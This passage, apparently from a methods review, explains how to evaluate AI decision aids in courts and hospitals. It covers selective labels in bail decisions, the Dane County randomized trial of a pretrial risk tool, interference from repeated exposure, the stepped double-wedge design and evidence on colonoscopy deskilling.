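A hospital might reasonably ask why it should test people and an AI together if the AI does better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude in the 2024 review that, on the measures used in the experiments, it would have been better on average to use the human alone or the AI alone. In the radiology experiment, when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who had seen its estimate. The radiologists also took about 4 percent longer with the estimate.

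Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result this way, since clinicians had already collected and summarized the facts of each case. The same preformulation gap affects high scores from today's much stronger models. People may also know things that the AI doesn't. In the radiology data, a statistical combination of the radiologists' unaided estimates and the AI's had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Handing every case to the AI would lose that information, and it would remove the screeners who caught faulty scores in Allegheny County.

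The score for the AI alone may also leave out some of what makes a decision good, as a score for predicting reoffending does in sentencing. Where the law requires a human to decide, a hospital or court can't let the AI decide alone, however well it scores.

A hospital could also divide the cases between the AI and radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate who should read each X-ray for one type of finding, given the AI's estimate and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should read almost all the X-rays. If it cost much more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. This plan would have made fewer costly errors than radiologists alone while using less of their time. But it was calculated from past readings, and radiologists who knew that the AI had already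 taken the easy cases might read the rest differently, so a hospital would have to test the plan before relying on it.

The human-AI pair is still worth testing, because it is what most hospitals and courts use or are considering. But an institution that is free to automate some of its decisions needs to compare the pair with the AI alone, not just with unaided people. An institution that can't automate them can still use the AI-alone score to see how much good advice its staff are failing to use. When the right answers are known, getting that score usually takes little more than running the AI on the same cases, yet only about one in eight of the experiments in the 2026 review reported it.

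## Scoring decisions when some outcomes are never observed

If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court can see whether police arrest that person again, but if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what would have happened outside. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A researcher who scored only the released defendants would count only the mistakes that came from being too lenient, so a judge who jailed nearly everyone would score best.

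A researcher who fills in the missing outcomes with those of similar defendants whom the judge released can be misled, because judges often see things that aren't in the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that this unrecorded information compounds the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose two 22-year-olds have identical records, and the judge jails the one who has just threatened a witness. If the researcher assumes that he would have behaved like the other man if released, jailing him looks needlessly harsh. A tool that has no data on the threat and would release both men then looks better than it is.

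Medicine has the same problem. If doctors stop life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect but clinically meaningful. If the experts share the treating doctors' pessimism, though, their guesses will tend to confirm the doctors' decisions.

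### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues described this as the selective labels problem in 2017. They and Kleinberg and colleagues, who published a large study of bail decisions in 2018, partly addressed it by using differences between judges. Courts often assign cases roughly at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 and the strict judge releases 80. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90 releases, whose outcomes are all known, and has the tool pick the 10 riskiest to jail. If the remaining 80 have fewer rearrests than the strict judge's 80 releases, the tool is better than the strict judge at choosing the 10 additional defendants to jail.

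This method can't show what would happen if a tool released people whom even the lenient judge jailed. It also depends on how cases actually reach judges, whereas an experiment can guarantee the conditions it needs by design, as Ben-Michael and colleagues point out. Finally, it compares a tool with judges, but a court usually wants to know whether judges decide better with the tool than without it.

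### Randomizing the advice

Ben-Michael and colleagues answer that question by randomizing which cases come with the tool's advice. Judges in their trial either released a defendant without requiring money or set cash bail, which the defendant had to deposit before leaving jail. Some defendants pay and go home, so bail doesn't always mean detention. But the data have the same gap, because nobody sees what a defendant given bail would have done if released without it.

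The method needs three assumptions. First, the cases with and without advice must be alike, apart from differences that the researchers recorded and can adjust for. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of landing in either group. If a court always showed the advice in violent cases, there would be no violent cases without it for comparison. Deciding by coin toss whether to show the advice satisfies both assumptions. Third, as at the clinic, the advice must affect the defendant only through the judge's decision.

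The method doesn't assume anything about how judges decide. They may rely on a defendant's manner, a lawyer's argument or anything else the researchers never see.

A judge can make two kinds of mistake here. One is to release someone whom police then rearrest, which statisticians call a false negative. The other, a false positive, is to set bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine the two into a single loss,

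*R* = missed rearrests + *ℓ* × needless bail,

where both are shares of all cases and *ℓ* says how bad one needless bail is compared with one missed rearrest. If *ℓ* is 1, the loss is simply the share of decisions that were wrong. At the invented clinic, where a missed fracture was four times as bad as a needless splint, *ℓ* would be 0.25.

The court can count missed rearrests in each group, but not needless bail. It can still work out how much the advice changed needless bail. Everyone who would stay out of trouble if released either gets released, which makes for a successful release, or gets bail needlessly. So in each group,

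successful releases + needless bail = share who would stay out of trouble if released.

Nobody knows the number on the right, but randomization makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the advice reduces successful releases by some amount, it must therefore increase needless bail by exactly that amount. The difference in loss is

*R*(with advice) − *R*(without advice) = change in missed rearrests − *ℓ* × change in successful releases,

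and the court can observe everything on the right-hand side except *ℓ*, which is a value judgment. A negative result means that the advice improved decisions.

An invented trial with 1,000 cases in each group shows how this works.

| Cases | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested | 140 | 115 | −25 |
| Released and not rearrested | 560 | 525 | −35 |
| Given bail | 300 | 360 | +60 |

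Missed rearrests fall by 25, or 0.025 of all cases. Successful releases fall by 35, so needless bail rises by 0.035 of all cases. The advice changes the loss by −0.025 + 0.035*ℓ*, so it reduces the loss only if *ℓ* is below about 0.71. It is therefore an improvement for someone who thinks a needless bail is half as bad as a missed rearrest, but not for someone who thinks the two are equally bad.

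The total number of mistakes remains unknown. If 100 of the 300 people given bail without advice didn't need it, then 135 of the 360 given bail with advice didn't need it, and the judges made 240 mistakes without advice and 250 with it. If 250 of the 300 didn't need it, the judges made 390 mistakes without advice and 400 with it. In both cases the advice leads to 10 more mistakes.

Someone who looked only at released defendants would miss this, because their rearrest rate falls from 20 percent (140 of 700) to 18 percent (115 of 640), which looks like an improvement. The advice did, in a sense, help judges choose whom to detain. If they had picked the 60 additional people at random from the 700 they used to release, they would have prevented only 12 of these missed rearrests instead of 25. Whether preventing 25 is good enough depends on *ℓ*.

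An analyst can calculate the difference in loss between the two groups by scoring each case 1 for a release that ends in a rearrest, −*ℓ* for a release that doesn't, and 0 for bail, then taking the difference between the groups' average scores. With real data, the analyst would also calculate a margin of error for each value of *ℓ* to find the values at which the advice clearly helps or harms.

In the invented trial, that margin would be too wide for any firm conclusion. Even the fall of 25 missed rearrests could easily be due to chance. At *ℓ* = 1, a trial would need about 78,000 cases in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 10 mistakes per 1,000. Randomization removes the bias from selective labels, but estimates from a small trial are still imprecise.

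### What the tool would do alone

The trial can't directly show whether the tool would do better without the judge, because it has no group in which the tool decides. But researchers can calculate the tool's recommendation for every case. Suppose they do this for the 1,000 invented cases in which the judge received no advice.

| | Tool recommends release | Tool recommends bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge released** | 500 (80 rearrested) | 200 (60 rearrested) |
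| **Judge set bail** | 100 (outcome if released unknown) | 200 (outcome if released unknown) |

The judge and the tool score the same on the 700 cases where they agree. Among the 200 people the judge released but the tool would not have, the tool would avoid 60 missed rearrests and add 140 needless bails. At *ℓ* = 1, the tool would therefore make 80 more mistakes than the judge on these 200 people.

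We don't know whether the 100 people whom the tool would release but the judge did not would have been rearrested. If all of them would have been, the tool would make another 100 mistakes. If none would have been, it would avoid 100 of the judge's mistakes. Overall, the tool alone would make between 20 fewer and 180 more mistakes than the judge, so we can't tell from these data which is better.

The range gets narrower when judges set bail less often for people the tool would release. Each case where they do adds 1 + *ℓ* to the width, because it could be a missed rearrest by the tool or a needless bail by the judge. If there were 50 such people instead of 100, the tool would make between 30 and 130 more mistakes than the judge, so the judge would be better whatever the missing outcomes were.

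Data from the group with advice can also narrow the range. Suppose judges with advice set bail for only 60 of the 600 people the tool would release, and that among the other 540, 92 are rearrested and 448 are not. Between 92 and 152 of the 600 would then be rearrested if released. Randomization makes the groups alike, so the same limits apply to the group without advice. There, 80 of these rearrests were observed among people the judge released, so between 12 and 72 of the 100 people with unknown outcomes would also be rearrested if released. The tool alone would then make between 4 and 124 more mistakes than the judge, so the judge is preferable at *ℓ* = 1, leaving chance aside.

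Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the range cannot be narrowed without further assumptions. The method also works for tools that were not part of the trial, as long as researchers can run them on the same records. A court could therefore use old trial data to screen a new model before any judge sees its advice.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to give scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of a violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation that reflects local policy. From mid-2017 through 2019, the judicial officer at a defendant's first hearing received the scores and recommendation in a randomly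 chosen half of cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a paper on evaluating such tools, suggests that randomizing access to a tool's output in this way may be the ideal trial.

The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. For simplicity, the next table calls the officer a judge, as the researchers do.

| Percent of cases | Without advice | With advice |
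|---|---|---|
| Judge released, tool recommended release | 54.1 | 57.3 |
| Judge set bail, tool recommended bail | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| Judge released, tool recommended bail | 20.7 | 17.1 |
| Judge set bail, tool recommended release | 9.4 | 7.4 |

The judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its advice. Overall use of bail was about 25 percent in both groups, so the advice mainly changed who got bail. The advice had no statistically significant effect on missed rearrests, needless bail or the two combined.

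Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the estimates don't rule out effects that a court would care about. Their slides for a 2025 talk list the underlying counts, with slightly more rearrests than in the published paper. A simple comparison of those counts, without the published adjustments for defendants' characteristics, puts the change in the error rate at −1.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −9 to +5.5. The trial therefore provides no good evidence that the advice improved decisions, but it doesn't show that the effect was zero.

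The tool alone would have been harsher than the judge and would have set needless bail significantly more often, but the two did not clearly differ in missed rearrests. Whether the tool would have been worse overall depends on *ℓ*, which is how bad a needless bail is relative to a missed rearrest. The judge alone was clearly preferable when *ℓ* was at least 1.78. At lower values, including equal weights, the result was ambiguous. The tool alone was not clearly preferable at any value from 0.01 to 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues' summary that algorithms classify worse than the judge is therefore stronger than their main result for new crimes. For missed court dates and violent crimes, however, they did find that the tool made significantly more errors at equal weights.

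A value of 1.78 or more could be reasonable. In Stevenson and Mayson's survey, the median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary. If bail keeps someone in jail for several days, and many rearrests are for offences less serious than burglary, a needless bail could well be the worse mistake. It probably isn't the worse mistake if most defendants pay quickly and go home.

The researchers also looked for cases where the advice might help. The best rule they found was to show it only when a defendant had fairly high scores and a flag for violence. This would have lowered the error rate by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing it.

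To show that the method works for other tools, Ben-Michael and colleagues had Llama 3 decide the same cases. It set needless bail much more often than the judge. This result doesn't show how current models would do. The test was also hard for any model, because Llama 3 received only the inputs to the risk tool, while the judge could also read a police statement and hear from a defence lawyer. According to their slides, the instructions asked for a yes-or-no answer first and an explanation afterwards, so the model had no chance to reason before deciding.

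The third assumption of the method may not hold perfectly in Dane County. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the scores in the cases with advice, and a lawyer might mention them to a client. According to a timeline by the research organization MDRC (2023), pretrial caseworkers received the scores for all assessed cases only after the trial ended, which suggests that they received them for some cases during it. If caseworkers watched high-scoring defendants more closely, the scores could affect the defendants' behaviour even when the judge's decision stayed the same.

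### The final results

All these error estimates come from interim data covering about 40 percent of the trial's cases. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the data include only the first 12 of the 30 months of randomization, with one year of follow-up. The researchers present the estimates as an illustration of the method.

The final report appeared before the published paper on the method. A summary of that report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), again showed modest changes in decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, release without cash bail fell from 58 percent without the advice to 45 percent with it, mostly because more of them got bail of $500 or less. But 28 percent of defendants in the group with advice were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27 percent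 in the group without it, a difference that chance could explain. The advice also had no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo, announced that in January 2020 the county would start providing the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody. The county didn't learn until four years later that the trial had found neither benefit nor harm.

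Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of effect. First, the tool may not have predicted risk very well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Second, bail itself may have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if given bail. If these people were spread evenly across the scores, even the 13-point change in decisions for high-risk defendants would affect the behaviour of fewer than 1 in 100 high-risk defendants.

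This summary doesn't report how the advice changed missed rearrests and needless bail in the full trial, so the final results show more about what happened to defendants than about the quality of the decisions.

### Counting what happens after bail

The loss *R* depends only on what a defendant would do if released, so it counts bail as correct whenever release would have led to a rearrest, even if bail doesn't prevent one. If Griffin and colleagues are right that only about 5 percent of defendants respond to bail, most of the bail decisions counted as correct did not prevent a rearrest.

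Defendants fall into four types when we also consider the outcome under bail. This table uses the names from *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

| Type | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested if given bail? | How *R* scores bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | Needless |
| Backlash | No | Yes | Needless |
| Preventable | Yes | No | Correct |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | Correct |

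A court might reasonably treat all four differently. Bail for a "backlash" defendant, who might lose a job in jail and then turn to theft, does more harm than bail for a safe one. Bail for a "hopeless" defendant may delay a crime but doesn't stop it. Imai and colleagues therefore let the payoff depend on both outcomes. They require only that the payoff be the sum of a value for each outcome, with neither value depending on the other outcome.

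When there are only two possible decisions, comparing judges with and without advice under this richer payoff requires no extra assumptions. The parts that nobody can observe are again the same in both groups and cancel out. To score each way of deciding separately, or to give an exact figure for the tool alone, Imai and colleagues need a much stronger assumption, which is that the judge's choice is unrelated to how the defendant would behave under either decision, after accounting for everything on record. The earlier example of the threatened witness would violate this assumption if the threat wasn't in the file.

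The researchers defend the assumption for a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from files, without seeing or hearing the defendant. The researchers obtained the same files, including the arresting officer's statement, and used a language model to turn the text into numbers they could adjust for. The assumption is much more believable here than it would be in a courtroom. It could still fail if a judge remembers a defendant from an earlier case or notices something in an officer's wording that the adjustment misses.

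Their data, from 9,855 cases, also show why someone might accept the stronger assumption. In Dane County the tool was usually harsher than the judge, but in Utah the judge was usually harsher than the tool. Utah judges set cash bail against the tool's recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases decided without its advice and 46.1 percent of all cases decided with it. At *ℓ* = 1, the range for the tool alone could therefore be as wide as about 92 percentage points, compared with about 15 in Dane County. A range anywhere near that wide would be useless to a court, though recorded facts about the defendants might narrow it.

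Both methods also assume that showing the advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in others, which is doubtful when the same judge alternates between cases with and without it. To make the assumption more plausible, both teams analysed only each defendant's first arrest in the study. This keeps a decision about someone's first arrest from influencing the data on their second, but it doesn't stop the tool's recommendation for one defendant from influencing the judge's decision about the next.

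## Whom to randomize, and what repeated use changes

In the Dane County trial, the same judge saw the tool's advice for some defendants and not for others. After a few hundred cases, the judge may have learned which records the tool scores as risky and started to apply its logic to defendants whose scores stayed hidden. Or the judge may have decided that advice shown only half the time isn't worth reading. Either way, advice on earlier cases would change decisions on later ones, which statisticians call interference. Comparing cases with and without advice would then not show what happens when a court provides the advice every time.

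Researchers can reduce this problem by randomizing clinicians instead of cases, as a trial in Kenya did, or by randomizing whole hospitals. But each larger unit requires a bigger trial and brings its own biases.

### Cases, decision-makers and sites

When researchers randomize cases, every doctor treats patients in both groups. An excellent doctor raises both averages, so differences between doctors largely cancel out. When researchers randomize doctors, those without the tool never see its advice, but one group may happen to get the better doctors. To make up for this, the trial needs more patients, by a factor of

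1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of patients per doctor. The ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between doctors.

Suppose a chain of clinics like the hypothetical one wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of correct decisions from 80 to 85 percent.

| Unit randomized | Patients per unit | ICC | Patients needed | Units needed |
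|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | – | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Doctor | 100 | 0.02 | 5,400 | 54 |
| Clinic | 1,000 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 20 |

Here, even an ICC as small as 0.02 means that a typical doctor's accuracy is almost 6 points above or below the average. That difference affects all 100 of the doctor's patients, so they give the researchers less information than 100 patients with 100 different doctors would.

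The chain might still have to randomize clinics. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that clinicians influence each other's opinion of a tool and compete for the same resources. If a tool leads some doctors to send more patients to intensive care, fewer beds remain for their colleagues' patients, and the tool will look better than it is. Randomizing whole sites keeps such effects within one group. But with only 20 clinics, a chance event at one of them, such as losing its best radiologist halfway through, can distort the result.

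A crossover trial is a cheaper compromise. Each doctor works for one period with the tool and another without it, in random order. This removes differences between doctors from the comparison, but doctors who use the tool first may still be influenced by it when they work without it.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026. Of these, 189 randomized decision-makers (65 of them in a crossover), 52 randomized single decisions and 11 randomized groups such as sites. Another 21 did not randomize and had people do each task without AI, then repeat it with AI. People used the AI more than once in all 274 trials, but only 51 trials examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the AI was removed. That count is approximate because an AI tool screened the papers and read them first, and the one human reviewer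 corrected its classification of 36 trials on this point.

### How advice on one case can affect the next

Raji and Liu describe interference through a judge's responsiveness, *J*, which is the chance that the judge follows the tool when its recommendation differs from what the judge would have decided alone. Earlier studies mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of each judge. Raji and Liu let it depend on what the judge has seen so far, which the researchers running a trial partly control.

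They propose three ways this could happen. In each formula, *b* is the judge's starting responsiveness and *f* is a function that increases with the value in brackets. For each of the *i* cases so far, *Z* is 1 if the judge saw the advice and 0 if not.

Responsiveness may rise with exposure, because people like to handle cases consistently and rely more on information that is always there:

*J* = *b* + *f*((*Z*₁ + … + *Z*ᵢ) / *i*).

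The bracket is the share of past cases that came with advice. Responsiveness may instead fall as high-risk flags pile up, because a court or hospital can act on only so many. If *H* is 1 for a case that the tool flags as high-risk,

*J* = *b* − *f*((*Z*₁*H*₁ + … + *Z*ᵢ*H*ᵢ) / *i*).

Or it may fall as the judge sees the tool make mistakes. If *E* is 1 when the tool turns out to be wrong,

*J* = *b* − *f*((*Z*₁*E*₁ + … + *Z*ᵢ*E*ᵢ) / *i*).

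This last formula suits a hospital ward better than a court. A nurse soon finds out that an alarm was false, but a judge may wait months to hear about a rearrest and never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Suppose a court has two identical judges and a tool that recommends bail 10 percentage points more often than they would set it themselves. Suppose also that *J*, the weight a judge gives the advice, is 0.3 plus 0.4 times the share of past cases in which the judge saw advice. If both judges see the advice in a random half of their cases, *J* settles at 0.5 and the advice raises the use of bail by 5 points in the cases where they see it. If one judge always sees the advice and the other never does, *J* settles at 0.7 for the first judge, and the advice raises that judge's use of bail by 7 points. A court that plans to show the advice in every case needs the second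 figure, so randomizing cases would understate the effect by 2 points.

In general, when *f* multiplies the share by a constant *a*, and the tool recommends bail more often than the judges would set it by a share *ρ*, the judge-level estimate exceeds the case-level one by *aρ*/2. With either of the other two formulas, randomizing cases overstates the effect, by *aργ*/2, where *γ* is the share of cases with high-risk flags, or by *aρθ*/2, where *θ* is the tool's error rate. If *a* is again 0.4, these gaps are 0.6 points with flags in 30 percent of cases and 0.4 points with an error rate of 20 percent, which are too small for most trials to detect.

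The exposure formula also limits how far the Dane County trial could have underestimated the effect of advice. The judge disagreed with the tool in 30.1 percent of cases without advice and 24.5 percent with it, so *J* averaged about 0.19. If responsiveness rises in proportion to exposure, giving advice in all cases instead of half can at most double it. The advice would then raise agreement by at most about 11 points, compared with the 5.6 measured in the trial. That would be a meaningful difference, but the judge would still reject most of the advice that goes against their own view.

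Raji and Liu also ran a simulation with the Dane County data. They divided the real cases among two or three imaginary judges and generated new decisions from their own formulas. With two judges, the measured effect on decisions was largest when one judge saw all the advice and the other saw none. Changing who saw the advice altered the estimate by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Only 154 of the 1,891 cases involved non-white women, so any estimate for them is fragile. In one version of the simulation, *J* jumps from 0 to 1 once exposure passes a threshold, and the limit of doubling doesn't apply there.

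The results for the other two formulas are less informative. When a lower cut-off made the tool flag more defendants, the measured effect fell according to the paper's main text but rose according to its appendix. When the researchers made the tool more accurate, the simulated judges followed it more and the measured effect grew, as the formula requires. Across all the simulations, effects on whether decisions were correct usually changed about a tenth as much as effects on the decisions themselves.

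Raji and Liu assumed the formulas, so the simulation can't show that real judges behave this way. They also treated each recorded decision as the one the judge would have made alone, even when the judge had seen the advice. They describe the simulation as an illustration of their model.

They did find a hint of an exposure effect in the real decisions. On days when the judge saw advice in a larger share of cases, the judge agreed with the tool more often in cases with advice (a correlation of 0.26) and less often in cases without it (−0.18). They call this far from conclusive, and it may be an artefact. The average daily agreement rates they report, 70.1 percent with advice and 65.9 without, are both lower than the rates across all cases, 75.5 and 69.9. This could happen if they recorded zero agreement for days that had no cases of one kind. That would also produce correlations like these,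 even if the judge's behaviour never changed.

### The test that found no interference

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the Dane County researchers tested for interference by checking whether the judge's decisions on one hearing date depended on how many defendants had come with advice on the hearing date before. They repeatedly replaced the earlier date's assignments with new coin tosses and found that the real assignments predicted the judge's decisions no better than the simulated ones (*p* = 0.71).

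The test could easily have missed an effect. The data covered 274 hearing dates, and the researchers didn't know the order of cases within a day, so they couldn't check whether one case affected the next. In simulations, the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting interference only if the effect was large. Giving advice in every case on one day, rather than in none, had to multiply the odds of a harsher decision the next day by about 2.7. A judge who sets bail in 25 percent of cases would then set it in about 48 percent. The researchers therefore advise caution in interpreting the result.

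Raji and Liu object that even a much larger trial could fail to serve this test's purpose. Under their formulas, responsiveness depends on the judge's average exposure over all past cases. With a coin toss for each case, that average soon settles near one half, whatever happened the day before. The judge could be far less responsive than under full use, and shuffling the order of the cases would not reveal it. The test also measured only whether decisions became harsher. A judge who came to trust the tool more would be harsher with some defendants and more lenient with others, and these changes could cancel out.

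So the test provides some evidence against a strong influence from one day to the next, but almost none about whether half exposure has a different effect from full exposure. Answering that question requires a trial that gives different decision-makers different amounts of exposure.

### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that such a trial could measure. Suppose that after six months of a trial at the invented clinics, doctors decide correctly for these shares of patients:

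| Doctors' experience of the software | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Have it for the first time this month | 80% |
| Have had it all along | 76% |
| Had it until now, and have just lost it | 66% |

The **global effect** compares doctors who have always had the software with doctors who never did (76 − 70 = +6 points). This is usually what an institution wants to know before it adopts a tool. The **immediate effect** is the benefit to a first-time user (80 − 70 = +10). The **habituation effect** is the difference between long use and first use (76 − 80 = −4). The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The **skilling effect** compares doctors who have just lost the software with doctors who never had it (66 − 70 = −4). A negative skilling effect means using the software has made people worse without it, and a positive one means they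 have learned from it.

If researchers reported only the +6, readers wouldn't know that the software used to help more. When the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing advice only where it is most likely to help. When the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, doctors probably need practice before they use the tool on patients. Negative habituation may mean that doctors have started to accept all the advice or to ignore all of it. Researchers can't tell which from the four numbers, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews. Researchers could also track how often doctors follow right and wrong advice over time, if they know the right answers.

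All four comparisons have to come from the same month. Suppose a simpler trial found that the software's benefit fell from 10 points in the first month to 6 in the sixth. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could easier patients or doctors improving on their own. A trial can test whether habituation is the cause by giving some doctors the software for the first time in month six. If they also gain only 6 points, long use did not cause the drop.

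This example also shows how randomizing single decisions can overstate the software's benefit. If every doctor gets the software for a random half of patients, all of them use it regularly. Suppose this partial use reduces their accuracy as much as full use does. They are then right for 76 percent of patients with the software and 66 percent without it, a measured benefit of 10 points. If half as much use does half as much damage, the figures are 78 and 68, and the measured benefit is still 10 points. A chain that adopted the software would gain only 6. A crossover trial would overstate the benefit less. If half the doctors had the software first, their unaided accuracy afterwards would be 66 percent instead of 70, so the average without the software would be 68 percent and the measured benefit 8 points.

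The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi worked out the long-run bias for three simple patterns of behaviour, none of which includes loss of skill. The table applies their formulas to a tool that is right 80 percent of the time and that doctors see for half their patients, assuming that constant exposure can change the chance of following the tool by up to 20 percentage points.

| What happens with repeated use | Error in the estimated global effect |
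|---|---|
| Doctors follow all advice more often | 6 points too low |
| Doctors follow all advice less often after seeing mistakes | 1.2 points too high |
| Doctors get better at telling right advice from wrong | 10 points too low |

In the first row, blind trust improves decisions because the tool is usually right. Full use would produce more of that trust than half use does, so the trial underestimates the benefit. In the second row, the error is small because doctors lose trust only when they see a mistake, and this tool makes few mistakes.

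### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design they call the stepped double wedge to measure all four effects. An ordinary stepped wedge trial, familiar in medicine, introduces a treatment to different groups at different times. The double version also takes it away at different times. A five-month trial would randomly assign doctors to ten groups.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
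|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – | – |
| Starts in month 2 | – | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Starts in month 3 | – | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Starts in month 4 | – | – | – | AI | AI |
| Starts in month 5 | – | – | – | – | AI |
| Stops in month 2 | AI | – | – | – | – |
| Stops in month 3 | AI | AI | – | – | – |
| Stops in month 4 | AI | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stops in month 5 | AI | AI | AI | AI | – |

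In month 3, three groups of doctors have used the AI all along (those who always have it and those who stop in month 4 or month 5), and three have never used it (those who never get it and those who start in month 4 or month 5). Comparing the first set with the second gives the global effect. Comparing doctors who start in month 3 with those who have never used the AI gives the immediate effect, and comparing long-term users with these first-time users gives habituation. Comparing doctors who stop in month 3 with those who have never used the AI gives the skilling effect. The analysis repeats these comparisons in each month from the second on.

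Every group needs at least one doctor, so the trial needs at least twice as many doctors as months. Wang and Baiocchi also derive the group sizes that minimize the worst possible error.

This design gives less precise estimates than a trial that gives the tool to half the doctors throughout. With 20 doctors, two in each group, researchers could use 16 to estimate the global effect in month 2 but only 4 in month 5, while the simpler trial would use all 20 every month. To estimate the skilling effect in month 3, they would compare 2 doctors who had just lost the AI with 6 who had never had it. If doctors' accuracy varies by 6 points, as in the earlier example, the standard error would be almost 5 points even if the researchers knew each doctor's accuracy exactly, so a loss of 4 points would be hard to detect. Pooling several months would help, but not enough to make a 20-doctor trial informative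 about skill.

Wang and Baiocchi ran simulations to find when the double wedge design, which is unbiased but noisier, estimates the global effect with less total error than randomizing single decisions. When doctors gradually followed all advice more often, the double wedge had less error only with more than about 175 doctors if constant exposure raised their chance of following the tool by up to 20 points, or more than about 3,700 if it raised that chance by 5. When doctors lost trust after mistakes, the design needed more than 5,800 doctors even with the strongest change simulated. It did best when doctors learned to tell good advice from bad, because randomizing single decisions is most biased in that case.

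The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. At that size, a researcher who wants only the global effect will often do better to randomize single decisions and accept some bias, or to assign each doctor at random to have the tool always or never. The double wedge makes sense for a large health system that wants to know how using the tool changes people. Even then, it suits a tool that gives one fixed recommendation better than it suits a chatbot, whose answers depend on what the user types and may adapt to that user over time.

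### Do people lose skills?

Evidence that using an AI's advice makes professionals worse at working without it comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

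*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors kept working both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures after the change. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

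| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained significantly lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex. In a comment in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, Omer Ahmad of University College London called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of it.

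Workload is the strongest rival explanation. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and they used the freed capacity to take patients off waiting lists. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

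Budzyń and colleagues reply, in remarks quoted by The Hospitalist, that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. The later patients also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. But the suspension was national, so extra work could have affected every centre too. The AI-assisted procedures also found adenomas less often than the unaided procedures had before, although chance could explain that difference. A loss of unaided skill that the AI only partly made up for would produce this pattern, but so would anything that made all colonoscopies less thorough.

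It's also unclear how much worse off patients were. Doctors found practically the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest change.

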